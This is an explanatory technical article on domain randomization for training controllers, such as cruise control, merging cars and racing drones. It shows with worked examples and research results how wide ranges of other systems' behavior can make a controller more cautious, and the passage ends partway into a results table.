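# How Widely to Randomize Other Systems' Behavior When Training a Controller: Robustness Against Conservatism

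## What is being randomized, and what makes a controller conservative?

Domain randomization trains a controller in a simulator whose conditions change at random between trials, so that the controller still works when reality differs from any one simulation. Engineers mostly vary physical quantities such as mass and friction. When a controller shares its surroundings with other systems, such as other cars on a road, other computers sending data over the same network link, or other controllers on a power grid, engineers can also vary how those systems behave. Varying that behavior widely protects against surprises after deployment, but it can also produce a controller that responds slowly or weakly to every system, including the ordinary ones it encounters most of the time.

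### A car that follows another car

A controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now often a trained neural network, though a line of algebra can do the job. Adaptive cruise control is a familiar case. A sensor measures the spacing to the car ahead and the difference in speed, the controller sets an acceleration, the acceleration changes the spacing, and the sensor measures again. This loop from action back to observation is feedback. A simple version of the rule is

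$$a = k\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v) + c\,(s - s^*), \qquad s^* = s_0 + T v$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the speeds of the two cars, $s$ is the spacing and $s^*$ is the spacing the designer wants. That target consists of a fixed distance $s_0$ plus the headway $T$, a number of seconds of travel at the current speed. The numbers $k$ and $c$ are gains. A gain is how strongly a controller acts on a given error. If the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, a speed gain of 0.5 per second produces braking of 2.5 m/s², and a gain of 0.1 produces only 0.5 m/s².

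Gain also determines how long a correction takes. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 5 m/s and we ignore the spacing term, the follower's excess speed decays exponentially. The gap shrinks by a total of $5/k$ meters, which is 10 m at the higher gain and 50 m at the lower one.

Response time is the lag between a change ahead and the follower's reaction, and it can vary separately from the strength of that reaction. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) estimated the lag using *openACC*, a public database of car-following tests with 11 commercial cruise controls. They shifted the record of the follower's acceleration in time until it best matched the record of the speed difference. The estimated lag was around 2 seconds for two of the cars in normal driving, although many traffic simulations had assumed an instant response. These are hand-designed controllers, and emergency braking is a separate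 function with its own timing.

### Training in a simulator that is wrong

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts in a simulator that returns a numerical reward at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller's network to increase the total reward. The controller then has to work outside the simulator, which is always somewhat wrong. Engineers call this mismatch the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) attributes it to physical effects that the simulator omits, badly estimated parameters and the approximations of numerical integration. A typical example is friction, which simulators often underestimate. A controller trained in such a simulator may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

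Domain randomization deals with the gap by training on many wrong simulators instead of one. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, set out the usual procedure. At the start of each episode (one simulated run), the simulator draws a set of parameters. The controller acts under them while an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it. The next episode brings a new draw, and this continues until performance settles. The quantity that training tries to maximize is

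$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} r_t \right]\right]$$

We draw a world $\xi$ at random from the distribution $p$, run the controller with parameters $\theta$ in that world for one episode $\tau$ of $H$ steps, and add up the rewards $r_t$, weighting later ones slightly less through the discount factor $\gamma$. We average this total over many runs in that world, then over many worlds. We then look for the $\theta$ that maximizes this average.

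The most typical world counts in $J$ only through its share of the average. Training can therefore raise $J$ while lowering nominal performance, meaning performance in the expected condition, if gains in other worlds outweigh the loss.

Lee (2026) writes in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that "broader is not always better," since a controller trained across very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution may make the controller conservative and also makes the learning problem harder. These two effects need to be distinguished when experiments show a loss in performance, because a controller that has failed to learn can look much like one that has learned to be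 careful. Both works are concerned with physical parameters, and both present these claims as rules of practice, not measurements.

### Physics and counterparts

Engineers tend to randomize physical parameters over narrow ranges when they can measure the machine. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10% either way and mass by 5%, and adds a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds before a command takes effect.

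A counterpart is another system, automated or human, whose actions affect the controller and which may react to it. Its parameters describe how it behaves, including its gain, its delay, the headway it keeps and what it is trying to achieve. Designers sometimes combine several parameters into one setting. The simulated vehicles in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) each have an "aggressiveness profile" that sets desired speed, following distance, assertiveness in merging and limits on acceleration. The number of counterparts can also vary. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) placed from one to 150 road users in each simulated world. All ran copies of a single network, but with different vehicle types and different weights on goals such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights. Each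 copy received only its own settings, so it had to cope with road users whose intentions it could not observe.

A simulator can randomize both the physics and the counterparts. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving policy against copies of itself on a map of Tartu, Estonia. To vary the physics, the simulator drew a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle, along with hidden multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 on its steering and acceleration. To vary the counterparts, it drew vehicle dimensions ranging from bicycle to bus and a set of reward weights, including a collision penalty between 0 and 1, so that some drivers avoided collisions at all costs and others largely ignored them. Without the hidden multipliers, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a second driving simulator with more complicated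 vehicle dynamics. For the reward weights, Sisask and colleagues checked that drivers' behavior really differed, but this does not show that the variety helped.

Counterparts differ from physics in two ways that matter for choosing a range.

Other systems react to what the controller does. A road has the same friction whether a car brakes hard or gently, but the driver behind responds differently. Sampling a counterpart's parameters therefore fixes only its rule for reacting, and its behavior still depends partly on the controller. Some training setups remove this dependence on purpose. In *DriveMLP* (2026), the other cars replay recorded trajectories regardless of what the learning car does, which keeps the recorded human trajectory valid as a reference to learn from. *SimScale* (2025) compared reactive and non-reactive traffic when generating training scenes. Reactive traffic raised a composite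 driving score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, using somewhat fewer simulated scenes. The gain is small, and the comparison tests only whether counterparts should react, not how widely their behavior should vary.

Counterparts may also change after deployment in response to the controller itself, whereas physical parameters such as friction can change but don't adapt to how a car behaves. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, examined recordings from Waymo's automated cars for moments when a human driver cut into a lane. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human-driven cars, and a difference of similar size remained when they compared only events at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers either exploit the automated car's caution or have come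 to trust its smooth braking. The statistical effect is modest, and gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car. The data are also a snapshot, so they show that drivers treat the two kinds of car differently but not whether drivers learn over time. If the explanation is right, a range fitted to how people treat each other would be off-center for how they treat the new controller, and more so as they get used to it.

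### Four things that "conservative" can mean

In the sense that matters for randomization, a conservative controller gives up nominal performance to perform acceptably in unlikely or extreme conditions. Researchers also use the word for several kinds of visible behavior, which do not always occur together.

Low gain is one form of conservatism. A direct way to measure it is to impose a known error and record how strongly the controller acts, or how long the error takes to disappear. Response time has to be measured separately, as in the cruise-control tests. *SEIDM* (2026) calls the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard hand-written formula for car following, overly conservative because it typically accelerates at less than 0.25 m/s² even when a collision is more than 10 seconds away at current speeds. In the same passage, *SEIDM* also criticizes the model for leaving unnecessarily large gaps,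 which is a different fault.

Slow movement can be measured by speed or travel time. Speed alone doesn't show whether a car is driving too cautiously or is stuck in traffic, so *Projected Attainable Speed Space* (2026) scores how much room a car has to speed up and how much of that room it uses. Across ten lane-change events, the score tracked observed travel times closely, with an average coefficient of determination of 0.913 (1 would be a perfect fit).

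Safety margins are measured in distance or time, such as spacing in meters, headway in seconds, or time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Yielding and waiting need other measures. For intersections, *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) uses the average time vehicles spend below 5 km/h, the number of vehicles that get through per hour, and the share that nearly stop. These measures describe the traffic as a whole, so they reflect how one car's hesitation slows others.

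One vehicle can score very differently on these scales. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and graded each phase of each maneuver from aggressive to ultra-conservative. When following another car, it was conservative in 87% of acceleration phases and ultra-conservative in every cruising and braking phase. In 71% of cases, it waited several seconds after a pedestrian had cleared a crosswalk. But when another vehicle drifted into its lane from alongside, its early response was aggressive in 51% of cases. In simulated city traffic, it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Autoware is an engineered system and only an analogy here, but these results are a reason not to treat timid behavior as evidence of safety.

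The two senses of "conservative" that are easiest to confuse are a long margin and a weak response. In the car-following rule above, $T$ sets the margin and $k$ and $c$ set the response, so a designer can change either alone. Commercial systems let the driver change the margin with a button. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) fitted spacing against speed for a pool of such systems. For the Tesla Model S, the fitted spacing was 9.7 m plus 1.03 seconds of travel at the shortest setting, and 9.6 m plus 2.39 seconds at the longest. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), those spacings are about 41 m and 81 m.

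By the earlier arithmetic, with the speed term alone, a gain of 0.1 would use up 50 m when the car ahead slows by 5 m/s, which is more than the entire shorter spacing. A gain of 0.5 would use up 10 m. A weak response therefore needs a long margin to be safe, which is probably why the two often appear together, but a controller can keep a long margin and still respond briskly. The two also affect other cars differently: a long margin takes up road, while a weak response affects whether a braking disturbance grows from car to car down a line, which engineers study as string stability.

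### Width and weight

The range is the set of values from which the simulator draws a parameter. How often it draws each value is a separate choice, but the symbol $p$ in the formula for $J$ represents both. Danesh and colleagues give the usual condition for success, which is that the controller should perform in the real world if the randomization covers the real parameters. This condition concerns only the range. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. It also says that overly broad ranges make policies cautious without fixing the failures seen in deployment.

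A simulator can cover a wide range of behavior while making the extremes rare, as *DriveZero* (2026) does with emergency braking. Its simulator can make a car ahead brake at up to 10 m/s², about as hard as tires on a dry road allow. But it marks each vehicle ahead as a candidate for braking with a probability of only 3%, so most of the cars the controller follows never receive the command. A marked vehicle has a 5% chance of braking at each step, five times a second, so the average wait is 4 seconds.

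Weighting can also favor one end of a range. Sisask and colleagues drew the reward for staying near the lane center from an interval whose maximum is 100 times its minimum. They took half of the draws from below one tenth of the maximum, where uniform sampling would have placed about 9%. Of the methods examined later, automatic domain randomization moves the ends of the range, while active domain randomization keeps the ends fixed and changes how often training samples the conditions between them.

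Varying counterparts' parameters widely need not produce a wide range of behavior. Sisask and colleagues drew each driver's penalty for leaving the road uniformly between 0 and 1, but found that it affected how often drivers left the road only below about 0.25. Similarly, pairs of drivers who both had a collision penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions.

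## Why can a wider range make a controller more cautious?

A controller that cannot tell which counterpart it faces has to respond to all of them in the same way. If a firm response would end badly with one of them, the controller has to respond gently to all of them, including the ordinary ones. Two invented examples show how this works, one in which the controller decides how strongly to act and one in which it decides whether to act at all.

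### One gain for every neighbor

Suppose a controller has to remove an error $x$, such as a gap that is too long. At each step it makes a correction of size $kx$, where $k$ is its gain. A neighbor reacts to the correction and amplifies it by a factor $g$, so the error becomes

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1 - gk)\,x$$

A gain of 1 removes an error $x$ in one step when the neighbor is ordinary ($g = 1$), but if the neighbor amplifies the correction tenfold ($g = 10$), the same gain overshoots and leaves $-9x$, an error nine times as large in the opposite direction.

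The designer knows only that $g$ lies between $1/r$ and $r$. Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs for uncertain systems, often minimizes the worst case. Here the worst case is always at one end of the range. The weakest neighbor leaves a fraction $1 - k/r$ of the error, and the strongest overshoots by $kr - 1$. Raising $k$ shrinks the first number and increases the second, so the best compromise makes them equal:

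$$1 - \frac{k}{r} = kr - 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{2}{r + 1/r}$$

Domain randomization normally minimizes an average instead. The average squared error is $x^2\,(1 - 2k\,\mathbb{E}[g] + k^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2])$, which is smallest at $k = \mathbb{E}[g]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. If the simulator draws $g$ log-uniformly, so that a value between one half and 1 is as likely as a value between 1 and 2, then $\mathbb{E}[g] = (r - 1/r)/(2\ln r)$ and $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (r^2 - 1/r^2)/(4\ln r)$, so the best $k$ is again $2/(r + 1/r)$. Minimizing the sum of squared errors over all later steps gives the same gain, so the caution doesn't come from considering only the next step.

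The table shows what happens when this controller meets an ordinary neighbor, with $g = 1$.

| Range of $g$ | Gain $k$ | Error left after one step | Steps to cut the error to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1/2 to 2 | 0.80 | 20% | 2 |
| 1/4 to 4 | 0.47 | 53% | 5 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 0.20 | 80% | 14 |

The ordinary neighbor is the same in every row. The controller is slower only because it might have been paired with a different one. The lower gain keeps it stable with the tenfold amplifier, where a gain of 1 would multiply the error by nine at every step, but a gain of 0.20 shrinks it by about 2% per step.

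The shape of the range matters as well as its width, because the worst-case gain is one divided by the range's midpoint. A range from 1/10 to 10 allows equal factors above and below 1, but its midpoint is 5.05, so the worst-case gain is about 0.2. A range from $1 - w$ to $1 + w$, with $w$ below 1, has a midpoint of 1, so the worst-case gain stays at 1 however wide the range becomes. If the simulator draws uniformly from this second range, the average-case gain is $1/(1 + w^2/3)$, which is 0.92 at $w = 0.5$ and never drops below 0.75. Extending a range only downward raises the gain. For $g$ between 0.1 and 1, the worst-case gain is 1.82, which makes the controller overshoot with an ordinary neighbor.

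The average-case formula is older than domain randomization. Since $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ is the squared mean plus the variance, it can be written as

$$k = \frac{\bar g}{\bar g^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean of $g$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, derived the same rule for a system that accumulates its inputs with an unknown gain. He called it cautious control, because it acts less strongly when the estimate of the gain is uncertain. A controller that ignored the variance would use $1/\bar g$.

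Variance also appears in a theoretical result by Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025). *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* considers linear systems with a quadratic cost, a standard test case in control theory. The designer estimates the system from experiments and then randomizes around the estimate. The paper gives an upper bound on the extra cost compared with the best controller for the true system. One term in the bound multiplies the variance of the sampling distribution by the sensitivity of the cost to designing for slightly wrong parameters. Widening the distribution therefore raises the bound a lot for parameters that matter a lot to the design, and only a little for the others. A variance of zero would minimize the bound, but it would remove the protection randomization offers when data are scarce, so the researchers propose sampling uniformly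 from the parameter values that the data have not ruled out. The result concerns the parameters of the controlled system, not counterparts, and the bound holds only for fairly narrow distributions.

In this setting, making the extremes rare does not always make it safe to widen the range. Fujinami and colleagues note that the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize any group of systems with nonzero probability. In the example, a neighbor with $g = 10$ makes the error grow if $k$ exceeds 0.2, whether the simulator draws that neighbor half the time or once in a thousand episodes. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) restricts its problem definition to gains that stabilize every system in the range. The limit is less strict in practical training because episodes end, so the cost of a runaway error stays finite.

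Unknown amplification would do little harm if the controller could measure the effect of its corrections immediately. With continuous observation and no lag, the error would decay at the rate $gk$ for every positive $g$, so a high gain would suit the whole range. The problem in the example arises because $g$ is unknown and the controller cannot measure the effect of a correction during the step. Åström states the general principle for hand-designed linear controllers. High gain makes a system less sensitive to model errors, but only at frequencies where the designer knows the phase of the response, meaning its timing within a cycle, to within 90 degrees. At other frequencies, the gain around the loop has to stay below one.

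This makes variation in reaction time especially limiting. Åström considers a delay known only to lie between $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$. If the designer allows the phase to vary by at most 20 degrees, the crossover frequency, which roughly sets how fast the controller can correct errors, can be at most $0.35/(T_{\max} - T_{\min})$ radians per second. Corrections then take place on a time scale of at least about 3 seconds if reaction times vary by 1 second, and about 6 seconds if they vary by 2.

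### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Economists reached the same conclusion about interest rates and public spending, and then found exceptions to it. In 1967 Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy will affect the economy should use less of it. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, the central banker Blinder said that in practice this means policymakers should work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less." Blinder thought this wise but admitted that Brainard's result is not robust.

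Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, showed that uncertainty can strengthen the best response instead of weakening it. In his model, next period's error is $a$ times the current error, plus $b$ times the policy action, plus a disturbance. Uncertainty about the disturbance leaves the best response unchanged. Uncertainty about $b$, the effect of the action, weakens it, as in the gain example. But uncertainty about $a$, which governs how much of an error persists, strengthens it. Any remaining error will be multiplied by an unpredictable factor, making the next period more uncertain, so it is worth acting more strongly to remove the error early. This holds when acting is penalized, since otherwise the policymaker would already remove the whole expected error. In a second model, with a penalty that depends on the action and the error together,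 even uncertainty about $b$ could strengthen the response.

The Australian model is an example of the exception, because allowing for uncertainty made its best policy more active for most kinds of shock. But *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* warns that this result depends on how the model is specified, and that the change in response was quite small compared with the caution that most central banks practice.

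These hand-derived rules are for economies and apply here only by analogy, but they suggest that designers should ask which feature of a counterpart is uncertain. A wider range tends to weaken the controller's response, but this is not guaranteed. A wide range for how strongly other systems react to a correction should make the controller gentler, while a wide range for how quickly they let an existing disturbance grow could make it more forceful.

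### What memory changes

The compromise is necessary only because $g$ is hidden. Without noise, a controller that remembers one step can work it out. It applies any nonzero gain $k$, sees the error change from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and solves for

$$g = \frac{1 - x_1/x_0}{k}$$

At the next step it uses a gain of $1/g$, and the error disappears. For the range from 1/10 to 10, removing the error takes two steps with any neighbor. The controller with a single fixed gain needs 14 steps with an ordinary neighbor and about 150 with one at either end of the range.

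Memory can also let one controller stabilize systems that no single fixed gain can. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$ in which $a$ is either 1.1 or $-1.1$. Without control, the error grows by 10% at every step, and in the second case it also changes sign. A fixed gain $k$ stabilizes the system only if $a + k$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and no single $k$ does this for both values of $a$. But the rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which acts on the previous error, stabilizes both. Without control, two steps multiply the error by 1.21 in either case, so the rule can counteract the growth whatever the sign of $a$.

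Harder problems require a controller to remember more past states. In the same work, Fujinami and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum whose mass and length each varied between 0.5 and 5, and looked for a single controller that could handle ten sampled versions. The control cost started to fall substantially only once the controller could use five successive states. This experiment varied physical parameters rather than other systems' behavior, and its controllers were simple weighted sums of past states, not neural networks.

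*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) offers a broader theory. It treats domain randomization as a game in which one simulator is picked from a set at the start of an episode and its identity is hidden from the policy. The best policy in this game generally depends on the history of the episode, even though the best policy for any single simulator needs only the current state. For a finite set of simulators, the gap between the reward this policy earns in the real world and the reward of the best real-world policy grows no faster than about $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the episode length, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. A policy without memory cannot identify its surroundings, and in the worst case its loss per step does not shrink.

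Some of the loss from a wide range remains even when the controller uses its memory perfectly. When every pair of simulators differs noticeably somewhere, the bound on this loss grows only with the logarithm of $H$, but it also grows with the cube of the number of simulators and the inverse fourth power of how different they are. Many similar counterparts can therefore take a long time to tell apart. When the set of simulators is infinite, as with any continuous range, the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. Spreading the same draws over a range ten times as wide makes that probability about ten times smaller. These bounds are upper limits, so they show how the loss could grow, not how large it is in practice.

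Chen and colleagues also assume that the controller can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. If it can't, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, which is the worst possible rate. This assumption matters a great deal for vehicles, because a controller cannot crash, learn from it and continue driving. It has to identify the other driver using only actions that are safe with every driver it might face.

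Noise makes memory less useful, and caution worsens the problem. If each new error includes random noise with standard deviation $s$, the estimate of $g$ after one step is off by about $s/(k\,|x_0|)$. With an initial error of 1 and noise of 0.1, the estimate is off by about 0.1 at a gain of 1 and by about 0.5 at the cautious gain of 0.20. The lecture slides for DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) call the extreme case the turn-off phenomenon. High uncertainty weakens the control signal, which then yields less information, so the uncertainty rises further. The slides recommend cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so.

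In theory, the remedy is dual control, which uses each action both to correct the system and to learn about it. In Åström's numerical comparison, the best dual controller behaved much like the cautious one when errors were large. When errors were moderate and the estimate was poor, it acted more strongly, because the value of the information outweighed the disturbance it caused. Computing such a controller exactly is feasible only in very simple cases. A neural network with memory could learn something similar by trial and error, since an informative action early in an episode raises the reward later on. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2025) uses a recurrent network so that its vibration controller can infer the randomized physics from experience. In *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), the controller explicitly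 estimates the hidden parameters from past observations.

A delay in a neighbor's reaction postpones the benefit. If the reaction comes three steps after the correction, the controller must either wait or act on its compromise gain until then. It may also attribute the reaction to the wrong correction.

A counterpart that reacts raises a more basic difficulty, because $g$ may change. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) distinguishes domain randomization, where one draw lasts for a whole episode, from models that draw new values independently at every time step. In those models, the last value of $g$ doesn't help predict the next one, so memory is useless and the cautious gain is the best available. Real counterparts probably fall in between. A driver's temperament lasts for a whole encounter, but the same driver may tolerate a gentle nudge and resist a firm push, in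 which case a small test reveals little about the response to a large correction.

Counterparts may even differ in the direction of their response. One driver makes room when a car edges toward the lane, and another closes the gap. In the gain example, $g$ can then be negative. If its range is symmetric around zero, the average of $g$ is zero, so the best fixed gain is also zero and the controller does nothing. Fujinami and colleagues give a system whose input has an effect of either $1.1$ or $-1.1$, and no linear controller stabilizes both versions, even with memory. A nonlinear controller can try a small action, measure which way the system moves, and then correct. In a simulation by Åström, a dual controller of this kind controlled a system with little difficulty even though the system's gain varied tenfold and changed sign partway through.

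### Merging in front of an unknown driver

The second example turns this into a choice between three actions. A car is trying to merge in front of a neighboring car that will either yield or block. It can go immediately, wait for another gap, or probe, which means edging over, watching the reaction, and completing the merge or backing off. The payoffs are again invented.

| Action | Neighbor yields | Neighbor blocks | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
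|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Probe | 8 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Wait | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A designer who maximizes the worst payoff picks waiting, since nothing bad can happen. But waiting gives up 8 points whenever the neighbor would have yielded. This loss is called regret, the gap between a controller's payoff against a counterpart and the payoff of the best choice against that counterpart. Waiting has no regret when the neighbor blocks. A designer who minimizes the largest regret picks probing, which is never more than 2 points behind the best choice.

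The two objectives gave the same answer in the gain example because the right gain could remove the whole error with any neighbor, so the regret equaled the remaining error. They differ when some counterparts produce worse results than others whatever the controller does. A worst-case objective then concentrates on those counterparts, while regret concentrates on situations where a better choice would have helped. Robust control usually targets the worst cost, but Fujinami and colleagues use worst-case regret for the robust controller in their comparison and call that formulation nonstandard.

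Average return depends on the share $q$ of blocking neighbors in the training sample. Going earns $10 - 30q$ on average, probing earns $8 - 9q$ and waiting earns $2 - 2q$. Going is best when $q$ is below 2/21, or about 9.5%. Probing is best between 2/21 and 6/7, or about 86%, and waiting is best above 6/7.

The range always consists of the same two neighbors, one that yields and one that blocks. Whether the controller goes, probes, or waits depends only on how often the simulator draws each of them during training. Suppose 5% of real drivers block. A controller trained on that share goes and earns 8.5 on average. One trained on an even split probes and earns 7.55, a modest drop. One trained mostly on blockers, as might happen if the training procedure looks for difficult cases, waits and earns 1.9.

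Underweighting blockers can also reduce reward. If their true share is 20%, the controller that always goes earns 4, while the one that probes earns 6.2. Even when the share is right, the choice with the best average can lead to outcomes that a designer would refuse to accept. At 5%, going is best on average, but it ends in the −20 outcome once in every 20 merges. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to average-case training where safety or regulation requires good performance in situations that carry little weight in the average.

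One objection to worst-case training is that the worst case may be impossible. In one illustration, a robot looks for a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and is penalized for failed attempts. The bowl is never in the locked cabinet in real use, but an adversary that chooses the training conditions will put it there, so the robot learns to try less often than it should. Similarly, a simulated driver who blocks every merge would teach a self-driving car to attempt too few merges.

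Some methods optimize for something between average and worst-case performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes conditional value at risk, which averages performance over only the worst-performing conditions, up to a chosen share of the total. In the merging example, a blocking neighbor is worse for the controller whichever of the three actions it takes. If 10% of neighbors block and training counts only the worst half of the draws, blockers make up 20% of the counted draws, and the controller probes. If training counts only the worst tenth, all the counted draws are blockers, and the controller waits.

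Memory also matters, because probing helps only a controller that can respond to what it sees. A controller that can't probe must choose between going and waiting, and waiting is better once blockers exceed 2/7 of the sample, or about 29%. When blockers make up between 29% and 86% of the sample, a controller that can probe its neighbor merges when possible, while one without that ability stays put.

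Similar thresholds arise when the counterpart is also learning. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a game in which two agents earn 3 points if both choose action A and lose 6 if only one does. Choosing A is worthwhile only if the other agent does so with probability at least 2/5. At the start of training, both pick at random among three actions, so the probability is 1/3, and both learn to avoid A even though choosing it together gives the best outcome. As each agent chooses A less often, A becomes even less worthwhile for the other. The randomness here comes from exploration, but a designer's range full of unreliable partners would have the same effect on a learner.

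Preparing for unreliable partners need not make a controller passive, though, because the safe response in a cooperative task may be to contribute more. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) observes that agents trained together may learn to leave work that takes effort to their partner, and then fail with a new partner that doesn't do it. It proposes training each agent against a set of plausible deviations by its partner, and its experiments on several cooperative tasks support the idea. Whether training for robustness makes an agent more cautious or more active depends on which actions lead to bad results when its partner doesn't do its part.

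### Crash penalties and hard training

Other factors can also make a controller too cautious, and a wide range can make their effects worse. The most obvious is the size of the crash penalty. In the merging example, when the penalty for going in front of a blocking neighbor is 20, going stops being worthwhile once 2/21 of neighbors (about 10%) are blockers. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers that threshold to 2/201 (about 1%).

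*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) reports this kind of caution in a simple simulator, where a car learned to merge and to turn across traffic. Each other vehicle was randomly assigned one of three responses to the car coming close: yielding, ignoring it or accelerating. The car lost 50 points for a collision, earned nothing for failing to finish the maneuver, and earned between 10 and 60 points for finishing, depending on speed. When the researchers raised the collision penalty to 1,000 points to make the car safer, it often did not attempt the maneuver at all. Rough arithmetic shows why. Finishing in 5 seconds earned about 28 points, so trying was better on average than giving up if the chance of a crash was below about 36%. With the higher penalty, that limit fell to less than 3%. The experiment did not vary the range of the other drivers' behavior, so it shows the effect of raising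 the penalty when drivers behave differently from one another, but not the effect of widening that range.

This doesn't mean that published penalties are too high. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked under various published reward functions. Even under the most risk-averse one, the paper estimates, driving would still score better at 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. But a beginner crashes so often that, with a realistic penalty, staying parked is better than driving with its current policy. It may then never practice enough to improve. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy gets better. A wide range of counterparts probably makes this trap more likely, because the beginner faces the most difficult ones from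 the start.

The controller's network also has limited capacity. Identifying each counterpart and responding to it differently is a more complicated function to learn than one average response. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) therefore recommends a distribution wide enough to include experience similar to the real robot's but still practical for a network of finite size. In principle, a larger network and more data can compensate, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* lists the drawbacks: longer development, a higher risk of overfitting, and policies too large for the small processors in cars. It instead uses a conventional controller for the basic response and trains the network only to add corrections, so the network has less to learn.

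Extra capacity does not help if training can't make use of it. Fujinami and colleagues compared two kinds of controller with memory on a system in which the error doubles at every step, with or without a change of sign. The more general kind could in theory represent everything the simpler kind could, but after training its cost was 21.8, compared with 5.1 for the simpler kind. Their proof that training finds the best controller holds only when the sampled systems are similar enough, meaning that the range is narrow. Lee adds that careless randomization can teach a controller the wrong behavior if the simulator combines parameter values that would never occur together.

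Where the range lies can also affect how well training works. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, domain randomization did much worse than expected on a simulated running robot, the Half Cheetah, even though the policy had trained with varied mass and friction. The researchers then compared friction ranges of 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 1.5. With the second range, domain randomization became the most robust method they tested. They concluded that optimization difficulty partly explained the earlier result. The second range was slightly wider in absolute terms, but its largest value was only 3 times its smallest, compared with 9 times for the first.

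## How much performance do robots and vehicles lose to wide randomization?

In the most detailed experiment, racing drones lost between 10% and 19% of their average speed when randomization of their physical parameters increased from 10% to 30%. Other robots lost little or nothing, and some did better with more randomization. All of these experiments randomized properties of the machine or the ground it moves on, not the behavior of another system.

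### Racing drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to race two quadcopters, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. The smaller drone has about half the thrust for its weight that the larger one has, and its motors spin about 50% faster. The researchers estimated each drone's parameters, such as its thrust, its drag and how strongly each motor tilts it, from recordings of manual flights. They then trained four policies per drone, one on the unchanged estimates and the other three with each estimate varied randomly by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained a ninth policy, which they call the general policy, to fly both drones, so its training ranges covered both sets of estimates. For example, the thrust coefficient ranged from 10 to 30, while the estimates for the two drones were 14.3 and 27.1.

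Each network received only the drone's current state and the positions of the next gates, and set the four motor commands directly. It earned reward for getting closer to the next gate and lost 10 points for a collision. In the real tests, each policy made three 12-second flights around a figure-eight course with seven gates, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. The speeds and gate counts below are averages over those flights. The crash rates come from 1,000 simulated flights per policy.

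| Randomization | 3-inch: speed (m/s) | 3-inch: gates passed | 3-inch: simulated crashes | 5-inch: speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates passed | 5-inch: simulated crashes |
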